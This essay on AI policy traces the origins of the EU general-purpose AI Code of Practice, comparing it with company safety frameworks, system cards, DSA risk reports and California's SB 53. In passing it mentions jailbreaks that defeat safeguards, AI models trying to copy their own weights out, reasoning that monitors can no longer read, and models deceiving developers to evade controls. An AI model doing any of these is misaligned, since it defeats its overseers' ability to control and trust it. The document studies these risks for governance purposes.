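Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its release. By March 2025, seven of the twelve company policies provided for a possible halt to development, one of their more distinctive features. Withdrawal and recall, by contrast, are remedies from product-safety law and appear in Article 93 of the Act.

The companies' own policies had given them more ways to continue. Google DeepMind, for example, could run more precise tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI argues in its policy that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Measure 4.2 does not mention benefits, so a signatory that wants to rely on them would have to include them in its definition of acceptable risk and defend that to the AI Office.

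### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, changed company practice less than did the measures on deciding whether to proceed. It requires safeguards to withstand attempts to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions) or retraining it. Anthropic already required its stronger safeguards to hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. The Code gives examples of safeguards, such as filters, training a model to refuse requests, and releasing it to vetted users first, but doesn't specify which ones a company needs at each tier.

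The drafters were more specific about security. Under Measure 6.1, each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes such attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with good equipment but no existing access to the company. This description probably comes from the RAND security levels used in the second draft. The standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy is protection against "most attackers", which is harder to check.

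The goal must also cover insiders, which under the Code include AI models. A company must therefore protect the weights from dishonest employees and from a model that tries to copy itself outside the company's systems.

According to an appendix, companies should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights when moving them, check who has access at least every six months, and run background checks on staff. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. It can also introduce the security in stages as a model becomes more capable, the same conditional approach the companies took.

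These duties apply even to models that a company never releases, and end only when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because stealing it would give an attacker little advantage. Eleven of the twelve company policies already included some protection for model weights, and the Code adds a minimum standard that every signatory has to meet.

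### Who is responsible

Commitment 8 owes much less to AI companies. It closely follows the three-lines model, which many large companies use to manage risk:

- The first line is the managers whose work creates the risk and who are responsible for controlling it. Under the Code, these are executives such as the head of research or product.
- The second line supports and checks them. The Code gives this job to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or products.
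- The third line gives the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement works. The Code suggests a head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees all three. Companies can organise themselves differently, but the Code presumes that a company meets Measure 8.1 if it follows this arrangement in a way that suits its risks. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

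The Code's second draft recommended the three-lines model by name. Commitment 8 still includes the model's three roles, though it no longer uses the name, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of borrowing in the Code.

Company policies usually set out who makes decisions and who can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed, and the board and a separate trust review their decisions. The Future of Life Institute found less evidence of auditing. The audits that Anthropic and OpenAI describe mostly concern security, and the policies of Meta and xAI do not mention audits.

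Measure 8.3, on risk culture, has more precedents. It suggests that companies should have reporting channels that staff use and not retaliate against people who raise concerns. Anthropic's policy already included anonymous reporting and a ban on agreements that could stop employees from criticising its safety practices. OpenAI tracked and investigated reports from staff.

### What company policies mostly lacked

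Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who had given the drafters feedback during the consultation, wrote about the Code in AI Frontiers two days after the Commission published it. He called it a "massive step in the right direction" and thought its requirements for modelling and estimating risks were a major advance on what companies were doing.

#### Probability and severity

Companies generally tested what a model could do and compared the result with a threshold. A company could find that a model would help a novice make a known pathogen, yet not estimate how likely anyone is to try or how many people might die. Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm.

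CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the related criticism that companies had almost universally failed to define how much risk was acceptable. This is consistent with METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, because a company can say which abilities call for stronger safeguards without saying how much risk it will accept once those safeguards are in place.

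Papadatos describes the estimates as quantifying the risk, which overstates the requirement. The Code also accepts estimates in words, and gives "moderate" as an example. A company could meet the formal requirement with a label that gives the AI Office very little information, although it would have to use state-of-the-art methods to arrive at that label.

#### How harm would happen

Measure 3.3 requires companies to model the steps by which a risk could lead to harm. Papadatos says that companies often overlooked this, but several had at least started. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires a plausible causal path to severe harm before the company tracks a risk. Anthropic's May policy maps out attackers, their methods and the harm they could do. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works backwards to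 the events that could cause it.

These policies lacked detail that an outsider could examine. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their methods, their lists of scenarios or their complete risk models. Under the Code, a company has to develop scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies and use them in its modelling.

According to its glossary, the Code uses "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling" because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Companies usually said "threat modelling", so the Code seems to have adopted a familiar practice under a name that fits better with general risk management.

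#### The choice of risks

Each company chose which risks its policy covered. Papadatos found that none of the policies dealt comprehensively with all four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Meta's, for example, left out loss of control.

Harmful manipulation had the weakest basis in company practice. OpenAI's first policy covered persuasion, but its April 2025 version stopped tracking it as a risk, three months before the Code required every signatory to address manipulation. Anthropic had decided that the risk was not yet well enough understood to include. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025, after the Code came out. The Code's drafters had included manipulation since their first draft and kept it while the leading companies were dropping it or leaving it out. Company policies are therefore an unlikely source for this requirement, at least in its final form.

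Companies also have to look for risks beyond the four. Measure 2.1 sets out a process that starts from the types of risk in the Act, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. The company then considers the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as bias or making things up) and the circumstances in which people will use it. This process covers far more than the catastrophes that most company policies addressed, and it follows the Act's definition of systemic risk, which resembles the DSA's.

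#### Forecasts

A signatory has to estimate when it will first have a model in a higher tier than any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can use forecasts made with other companies. METR identified nine common elements of company policies, and none of them is a forecast of this kind.

The forecast is a company's estimate of how soon it will need better safeguards. Its own policy already gave it a reason to prepare them, but the Code adds a date that the AI Office can compare with what later happens.

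#### Incident reports

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 turns this into deadlines for a first report:

| If the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
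| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Some company policies included promises to tell governments about dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection. But these promises concern what a model might do, while Commitment 9 concerns harm that has already happened. Product-safety law is a much closer precedent. Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems, and the EU's rules on medical devices use the same ones. Only Commitment 9's five-day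 deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent in those laws.

#### How far the assessment holds up

The tiers are new in that signatories need measurable ones for all four compulsory risks and have to defend them to a regulator. Papadatos also counts it as an advance that companies have to decide beforehand what is unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release, and CSET makes the same point. But company safety frameworks were already meant to do this, and Anthropic had been doing it since 2023. Companies also keep some flexibility, since Measure 1.3 lets them revise their tiers.

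He also identified gaps. He would like regulators eventually to set the acceptable level of risk, as the US aviation authority does by limiting catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. He wrote that the Code does not cover models that companies use only for their own research. That exclusion is less clear than he suggests, because the Act's exemption for internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models, and Measure 4.2 covers a model's use as well as its release.

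Papadatos judges company policies by the standards of risk management in other industries. He co-wrote Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), which rates twelve of the policies on 65 criteria adapted from those industries. So it is unsurprising that he most praises the parts of the Code that look most like established risk management, those on modelling and estimating risk. Those parts must have a source other than the company policies.

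### General risk management as a source

The Code has a counterpart to each step in ISO 31000, and so, more loosely, do the company policies.

| Step in ISO 31000 | The Code | The original company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for judging risk | Tiers and other acceptance criteria | Capability thresholds |
| Identify risks | A structured search, plus four compulsory risks | Risks chosen by the company |
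| Analyse them | Tests, modelling, and estimates of probability and severity | Mainly tests of capability |
| Judge them against the criteria | A decision on whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | A comparison of test results with thresholds |
| Treat them | Safety and security mitigations, then a new assessment | Safeguards for each threshold |
| Monitor and review | Continuous testing, monitoring after release and a yearly review | Repeated tests and updates to the policy |

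Since both fit the table, the stronger evidence comes from the steps where the Code and the companies differ.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025) compared company frameworks with international risk-management standards. It found the frameworks practical and well suited to advanced AI, but said that they often left unstated basic matters on which the standards are strong, such as what counts as risk, why a company chose a particular threshold, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm.

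The Code's additions to company practice are very similar to this list. The Code requires companies to justify their criteria, search for risks systematically, estimate likelihood and severity, and check that their safeguards work. The memo came out after the Code, so the drafters cannot have used it, but the additions fit the drafters' stated aim of aligning these provisions with existing standards.

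However, general standards cannot explain the Code's capability tiers or its protection of model weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that even most AI-specific standards were developed for narrower systems. It also argues that the newer practices for advanced AI often differ from established risk management and may undermine it.

Under Measure 3.4, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm, but under Measure 4.1 it judges whether the risk is acceptable using tiers based on capabilities. This partial mismatch probably arose because the first measure follows the practice of risk managers and the second follows that of AI companies. A company could conclude that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and have no tier to compare that number with. The Code allows companies to include risk estimates in their tiers, which would solve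 the problem, but it does not require them to.

The second half of the two-source claim therefore needs correcting. The Code took its most distinctive measures from the companies, including capability tiers, tests of a model's full abilities and halts to development. It took the process around those measures, and most of what the companies had left out, from general risk management.

### One document for both purposes

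METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* is a practical test of whether a single document can serve as both a company policy and an EU Framework. METR wrote it from a developer's point of view. The template originally drew on the Code and *Common Elements*. The November 2025 version also draws on California's law on advanced AI, and its key marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from the California law and which come from neither.

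The template takes most of its headings, such as risk identification, acceptance and responsibility, from the Code. Its tiers draw on company practice, and METR says the Code does not prescribe them. The first tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. In the November version, a second tier begins at 40 hours. The safeguards for these tiers include RAND's security levels and identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking abilities.

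The tier for biological and chemical weapons relies on company practice even more directly. METR describes it as expert-level guidance that makes a non-expert much more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing over 100 people. To make this measurable, METR uses models such as Claude Opus 4 for comparison, whose developers had taken precautions because the models might have reached a similar threshold. A new model that does about as well on the relevant tests falls into the tier unless better evidence shows otherwise. A company that used this tier would rely on its competitors' judgements about their own models to meet part of an EU requirement.

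METR had more trouble defining a tier for harmful manipulation. Its August 2025 version of the template leaves the tier blank, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one. The template lists safeguards, such as publishing the model's instructions and monitoring conversations, but not the level of ability that should trigger them.

METR consulted the Code when writing the template, so the template is not evidence of where the Code came from. It does suggest that the two kinds of document are compatible, since METR could combine them without choosing between conflicting instructions. A company would still have to do a good deal of work to use the template. METR says that it may not fully comply with the Code and that its safeguards may not be sufficient. METR also says that it does not consider the template state of the art, which is the standard Commitment 1 sets for every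 signatory.

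## The Model Report compared with system cards and platform risk reports

A company writes one EU Framework for all its systemic-risk models. It then writes a Model Report for each model, or for several models that it can only explain together, to show the AI Office how it applied the framework and why it went ahead with the model or models. Developers already published system cards with their models, and large platforms already reported to the Commission on systemic risks. The Model Report resembles both, but neither had to include its most demanding part, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

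### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" of a page or two with each machine-learning model. The card would explain what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. A program that classifies faces can do well on average but much worse on women with dark skin, and a single overall score would hide that difference.

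OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long. OpenAI credited the idea of model cards but also covered the system around the model, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, and ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI described what the testers found and what it had done about it. It did not say how much risk it would accept, since it did not publish its first safety framework until nine months later. In the accompanying technical report, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute.

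Later cards also explain decisions made under a company safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 outlines the reasoning for releasing the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

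The 2026 system cards came out after the Code, so they cannot be sources for the Model Report. The earlier GPT-4 card could be a source, since it already combined dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and outside testing in one document about one model. The Code never uses the term "system card", so the evidence for this link is similar content rather than a citation.

### What a Model Report contains

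The first part, under Measure 7.1, is the closest to a system card. The company describes the model's architecture, abilities and training in general terms, and how it uses the model itself, including to develop or oversee other models. It also has to explain which principles it wants the model to follow, how the model should rank them when they conflict, and which requests the model should refuse. This part also includes the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

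If a company releases a model in several versions, it has to describe how their safeguards and risks differ. This would apply to a pair like Fable and Mythos. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases, and have covered arrangements such as trusted-access programmes less consistently.

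#### Reasons for proceeding

Under Measure 7.2, the company justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

A company might argue that its model is safe to release because a filter blocks dangerous questions about biology, and its testers got past the filter in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. That argument would no longer hold if, for example, somebody found a method that works much more often. If that happened two months after release, the company would have to update its Model Report.

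A company could try to avoid this by writing conditions so narrow that they never occur. The Code limits the benefit, because the company must also update its report after other developments that materially undermine the justification, such as a serious incident or a new ability. But the AI Office would still have to notice the development or rely on the company to report it.

#### Test results and random samples

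Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's full abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model is bad at hacking, that it refused to try, or that a software fault stopped it. The samples can help the AI Office tell which, and because they are random, the company cannot pick flattering ones.

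Five random samples can easily miss a fault that spoils only some runs. The chance that they include a spoiled run is about 67% if the fault spoils one run in five, but about 23% if it spoils one in twenty. In the one-in-twenty case, fifty samples would raise the chance to about 92%, so it matters that the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it isn't in the random sample.

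Even with samples, companies are hard to compare. GovAI points out that developers use different methods, baselines and formats for their biological tests, and the existing rules leave them considerable discretion. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) argues for evaluation and documentation requirements specific enough that a regulator in one country can interpret results produced in another.

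#### Safeguards, outside reports and wider changes

In the Model Report, the company describes every safety measure and its limitations. One limitation the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. For security, the company explains how its measures meet its Security Goal and how far they match outside guidance, such as RAND's. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

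Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over the publication of their findings.

Measure 7.5 has no real counterpart in the GPT-4 card. It covers information that could change how the AI Office thinks about risk from AI models in general. The Code's examples include a new way to improve models, a more practical way to train one across many separate sites, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The last example matters because some safeguards depend on reading that reasoning.

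This information could help the AI Office watch the frontier of AI development. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups worried that nobody at the Office had that job. They expected the Office to receive "unique information" from companies and wanted it to create a unit for technical foresight.

### The three documents side by side

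| | System card | DSA Article 42 risk report | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer | The platform or search engine | The signatory |
| Reader | Customers, researchers and the public | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public | The AI Office |
| Timing | Usually at release | Every year; public within three months of the company receiving its audit report | By market release, then updates |
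| What must be justified | Nothing under EU law, though a company's own framework may require reasons for release | No explicit duty to justify the remaining risk, but mitigation measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and when that would stop being true |
| Outside check | Optional; the developer chooses the testers | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
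| Publication | Public, with omissions the developer chooses | Public; the company may remove sensitive material but must explain this to regulators | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

There is stronger evidence than the table suggests that the AI Office's role as reader comes from the DSA. The drafters name Article 56(5) of the AI Act as part of the legal basis for the Model Report. Under that article, the AI Office must aim to ensure that companies "report regularly" on the measures they have taken and the outcomes. Article 45(3) of the DSA has a nearly identical passage about codes of conduct for platforms. Both articles also require reporting commitments to take account of "differences in size and capacity", and Commitment 7 lets smaller companies give less detail for this reason. The legal basis for reporting to the regulator can therefore be traced to the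 DSA's article on codes of conduct, rather than to its article on risk reports.

Article 42 more closely matches the division between a full version for regulators and a trimmed one for the public. But many laws protect confidential information in a similar way, so this is weaker evidence.

The Model Report's technical content is much closer to that of system cards. DSA risk reports have no equivalent of tests that bring out a model's full abilities, or of comparisons between model versions with different safeguards.

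The requirement in Measure 10.1 that a company keep extra files comes from product-safety law. These files include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and place in larger AI systems. The company provides them only if the AI Office asks, and keeps them for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market. EU product law usually sets the same period for technical documentation, as does the AI Act for high-risk systems. The DSA requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for only three years.

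#### Where the justification came from

The duty to justify the remaining risk is new compared with the GPT-4 card and the DSA, but it has precedents elsewhere. In its October 2024 policy, a month before the first draft of the Code, Anthropic said it would write a report making "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold before treating it as below that threshold. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long had to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

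The wording is closer to that of product-safety law. Article 9 of the AI Act, on high-risk systems, requires the remaining risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" to be acceptable. The Code also addresses both each risk and the overall risk. This pairing is stronger evidence of a connection than a general term like "acceptable" would be alone. The standard method for managing the risks of medical devices also uses the pairing.

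More unusually, the Code asks the company to state in advance when its justification would fail. The closest parallel is medical-device law, which requires manufacturers to set indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether a device's benefits still outweigh its risks. The Code applies a similar idea to a whole argument about an AI model and makes the company give that argument to its regulator. These elements are not new individually, but system cards and Article 42 reports don't combine them.

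### A calendar for one model

The dates depend on when the company notifies the Commission that its model meets the compute threshold. This example assumes that the company does so on day 0, a Monday, that it releases the model on day 45, and that there are no public holidays.

| Day | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Notifies the Commission |
| 28 | Has confirmed its EU Framework by this date |
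| 35 | Has given the AI Office access to the framework, if it confirmed it on day 28 |
| 45 | Releases the model and provides the Model Report, or an interim version |
| 66 | Has provided the full report, if it used the longest delay allowed |
| About 228 | Provides the first six-monthly update, counting from day 45, unless an exception applies |

The framework sets two deadlines, and the company has to meet both. The first is four weeks after notification, on day 28, and the second is two weeks before release, on day 31, so the company has until day 28. If it released the model on day 40 instead, the second deadline would fall on day 26, and the company would have until then.

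A gap of 45 days would be short in practice, because a company may have to notify the Commission months before training ends. The framework would still be due four weeks after notification, so the company would have to set its rules before seeing the finished model's test results.

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. To avoid delaying a release, the company can provide the full report up to 15 business days later, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must still provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information about wider changes. The AI Office could therefore receive the company's reasons at release but the test results that support them only after people have been using the model for about three weeks.

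This concession is smaller than it looks, because the AI Office does not approve models before release, and even a company that meets the normal deadline can send the report on the day of release. To examine the evidence earlier, the AI Office would need a different rule or would have to use its other powers.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The exception covers any such law that applies to the company, so American rules on classified information could limit what an American developer reports about weapons.

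#### Updates after release

A company has to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update in three cases:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to things like tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

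Some changes require an update sooner. If a new tool added on day 120 materially changes what the model can do, the company has to repeat the full assessment and update the report before making the change available. If the reason for the update comes from outside the company, such as a near miss involving a similar model, the company has a "reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

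Data on how people use a model should help companies decide when to update its Model Report. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatories, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment.

Each update needs a changelog. The one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows what a changelog can reveal. Most of its early entries are small corrections, but one adds links to a separate report on sabotage risk, published on 10 February, at least four days after the card. Another makes a change that few readers would otherwise have noticed, from a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level of ability to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original commitment.

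### When a company needs outside evaluators

By default, Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators independent of the company to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. The company must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report.

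A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if the company started looking early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company has to take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify in the report its use of this exception.

Finding an evaluator can take longer than the example calendar allows. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days, and most evaluations need at least 20 more. That adds up to at least eight weeks, or 56 days, even if the company signs a contract the day the call closes. To release on day 45, the company would have to open the call at least 11 days before notifying the Commission. A company that already works with a suitable evaluator could skip the call.

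The first exception depends on which model the company uses for comparison. This reference model can be one that went through the Code's full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out and was never assessed under it. The company also needs to know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why the choice of reference model matters. Anthropic said that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier and posed a very low risk of misalignment, but it rated that risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A company in this position might not qualify for the exception if it used an earlier Sonnet model as the reference, but might qualify if it used a more capable model with similar safeguards. The Code allows this if there is no material increase in risk over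 the chosen reference. That is reasonable when the reference was itself properly assessed, but harder to defend when the reference qualifies only because of its release date.

Independence is also difficult to define. The Code requires an evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but evaluation firms need income and there are few developers to pay them. In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

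The AI Office is also considering evaluators who would work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's to its staff, systems and unreleased models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop asks what these evaluators should be free to publish and on what grounds a company could delay publication.

The GPT-4 system card had already described outside testing before release, which OpenAI arranged voluntarily. A DSA auditor checks whether a platform has met its legal duties, whereas an evaluator under Appendix 3.5 measures what a model can do. Nobody outside the company has to check the whole Model Report before the AI Office reads it.

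The Code also includes something like the access to platform data that the DSA gives researchers. Measure 3.5 requires a company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, while a national regulator vets researchers under the DSA.

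### When the public sees a summary

Under Measure 10.2, a company has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary has to describe, in general terms, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The same test applies to a summary of its EU Framework, which it does not have to publish if all its models are similarly safe or safer.

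CSET regretted these limits, arguing that they significantly reduce public scrutiny of how companies manage risk. The Code already allows companies to remove details that are too dangerous to publish, so that danger does not explain why they should publish a summary only when necessary.

Whether a company must publish depends on what "necessary" means. The drafters probably meant the word narrowly, because otherwise they would have simply required publication, as Article 42 of the DSA does. One could still argue that publication is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers find mistakes that a company and a regulator miss. The company first decides whether publication is necessary, and the AI Office can disagree.

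The measure may change little for a company that already publishes detailed system cards, because a card could contain everything the summary needs. It matters more for a company that publishes almost nothing, but such a company could use the condition to justify not publishing a summary.

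## California's law as a comparison: company frameworks without platform law

California has no equivalent of the DSA, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring AI developers to write safety frameworks. A law built on company policies alone should lack whatever the EU took from platform law, so comparing California's law with the EU rules gives some idea of what the DSA added.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, then asked a group of experts how to regulate these models. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025.

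### What SB 53 requires

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold has no revenue test. Business groups objected to California's revenue test because small companies can also build dangerous models, and quoted the governor's experts, who had given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

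The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
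- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information does not count if people could find it elsewhere in much the same form. The original company policies made a similar comparison with search engines.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and review it every year. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
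2. setting thresholds, possibly in several tiers, for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of its assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
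8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure staff carry all this out;
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

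#### Incidents and internal use

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the requirement to report such deception a world first.

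California's law requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. An earlier version of the bill covered any unauthorised access to the weights. A company that has signed the EU's Code has to report a serious theft within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Code covers internal use but does not require a separate report like this. METR added a section on such reports to its example framework only after the California law passed.

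#### Penalties

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks or framework, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3%.

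### Evidence that the drafters used company policies

In a finding at the start of the act, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". The problem, according to the same finding, was that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail.

Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, said much the same. Anthropic told the legislature that the requirements would formalise practices it already followed, citing its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards. All three had reasons to say this. Wiener needed the governor, who had vetoed his last bill, to see this one as modest, and Anthropic benefits if the law holds its competitors to its own practices. But the finding is part of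 the law, and the text is consistent with it, since capability thresholds and the protection of weights are typical of company policies. The Code's drafters left no comparable statement about where their framework came from.

The capability thresholds were a late addition to SB 53. The 8 July 2025 version required companies to describe their tests and safeguards but did not mention thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding them on 16 July, six days after the Commission published the Code. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* covered the Code and the changes to SB 53 in the same week, so the timing allows for some EU influence. However, the committee credited the governor's experts, and companies had used such thresholds since 2023. The 8 July version already included the duties to publish a framework and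 a report on each model, so these cannot have come from the final Code, though Californian drafters could have read its earlier drafts.

The committee wrote that the bill "draws inspiration" from SB 1047, the AI Act and the experts' report, each of which stressed flexibility about whom the rules should cover. California is therefore not a fully independent case, but the documented EU influence is on the law's scope, not the framework.

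### Five points of comparison

| | SB 53 | EU rules, for a company that has signed the Code | Does the DSA explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Catastrophes of three kinds | Four compulsory risks, plus others to health, rights and society | Largely |
| Who judges whether the framework is adequate | Nobody | The AI Office | Partly |
| What the regulator sees | Public documents, incident reports and summaries about internal use | The unredacted framework and a full report on each model | Partly |
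| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each model, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | No |
| A ban on release when risk is unacceptable | Only if the company's framework contains one | Yes | No |

#### Harms

The range of harms covered is the best evidence in this comparison that the DSA shaped the EU rules. The committee's analysis discussed deepfakes, political manipulation, bias and society's reliance on a few large models, so California's lawmakers knew about these problems, but SB 53 covers them only if they lead to one of the catastrophes it addresses. Most company policies left them out too. The EU rules cover them because of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which closely resembles the DSA's list of systemic risks.

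The EU's coverage is also broader for cyberattacks. An earlier version of SB 53 covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would seem to exclude an attack on a power grid that a criminal group directed itself with a model's help. The Code requires a company to consider whether its model makes such attacks easier.

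#### Who judges the framework

In a September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could set its thresholds very high, describe them honestly, follow its framework, and still comply with the law. The attorney general can act if the company leaves out a required subject or breaks a promise, but cannot order a better framework.
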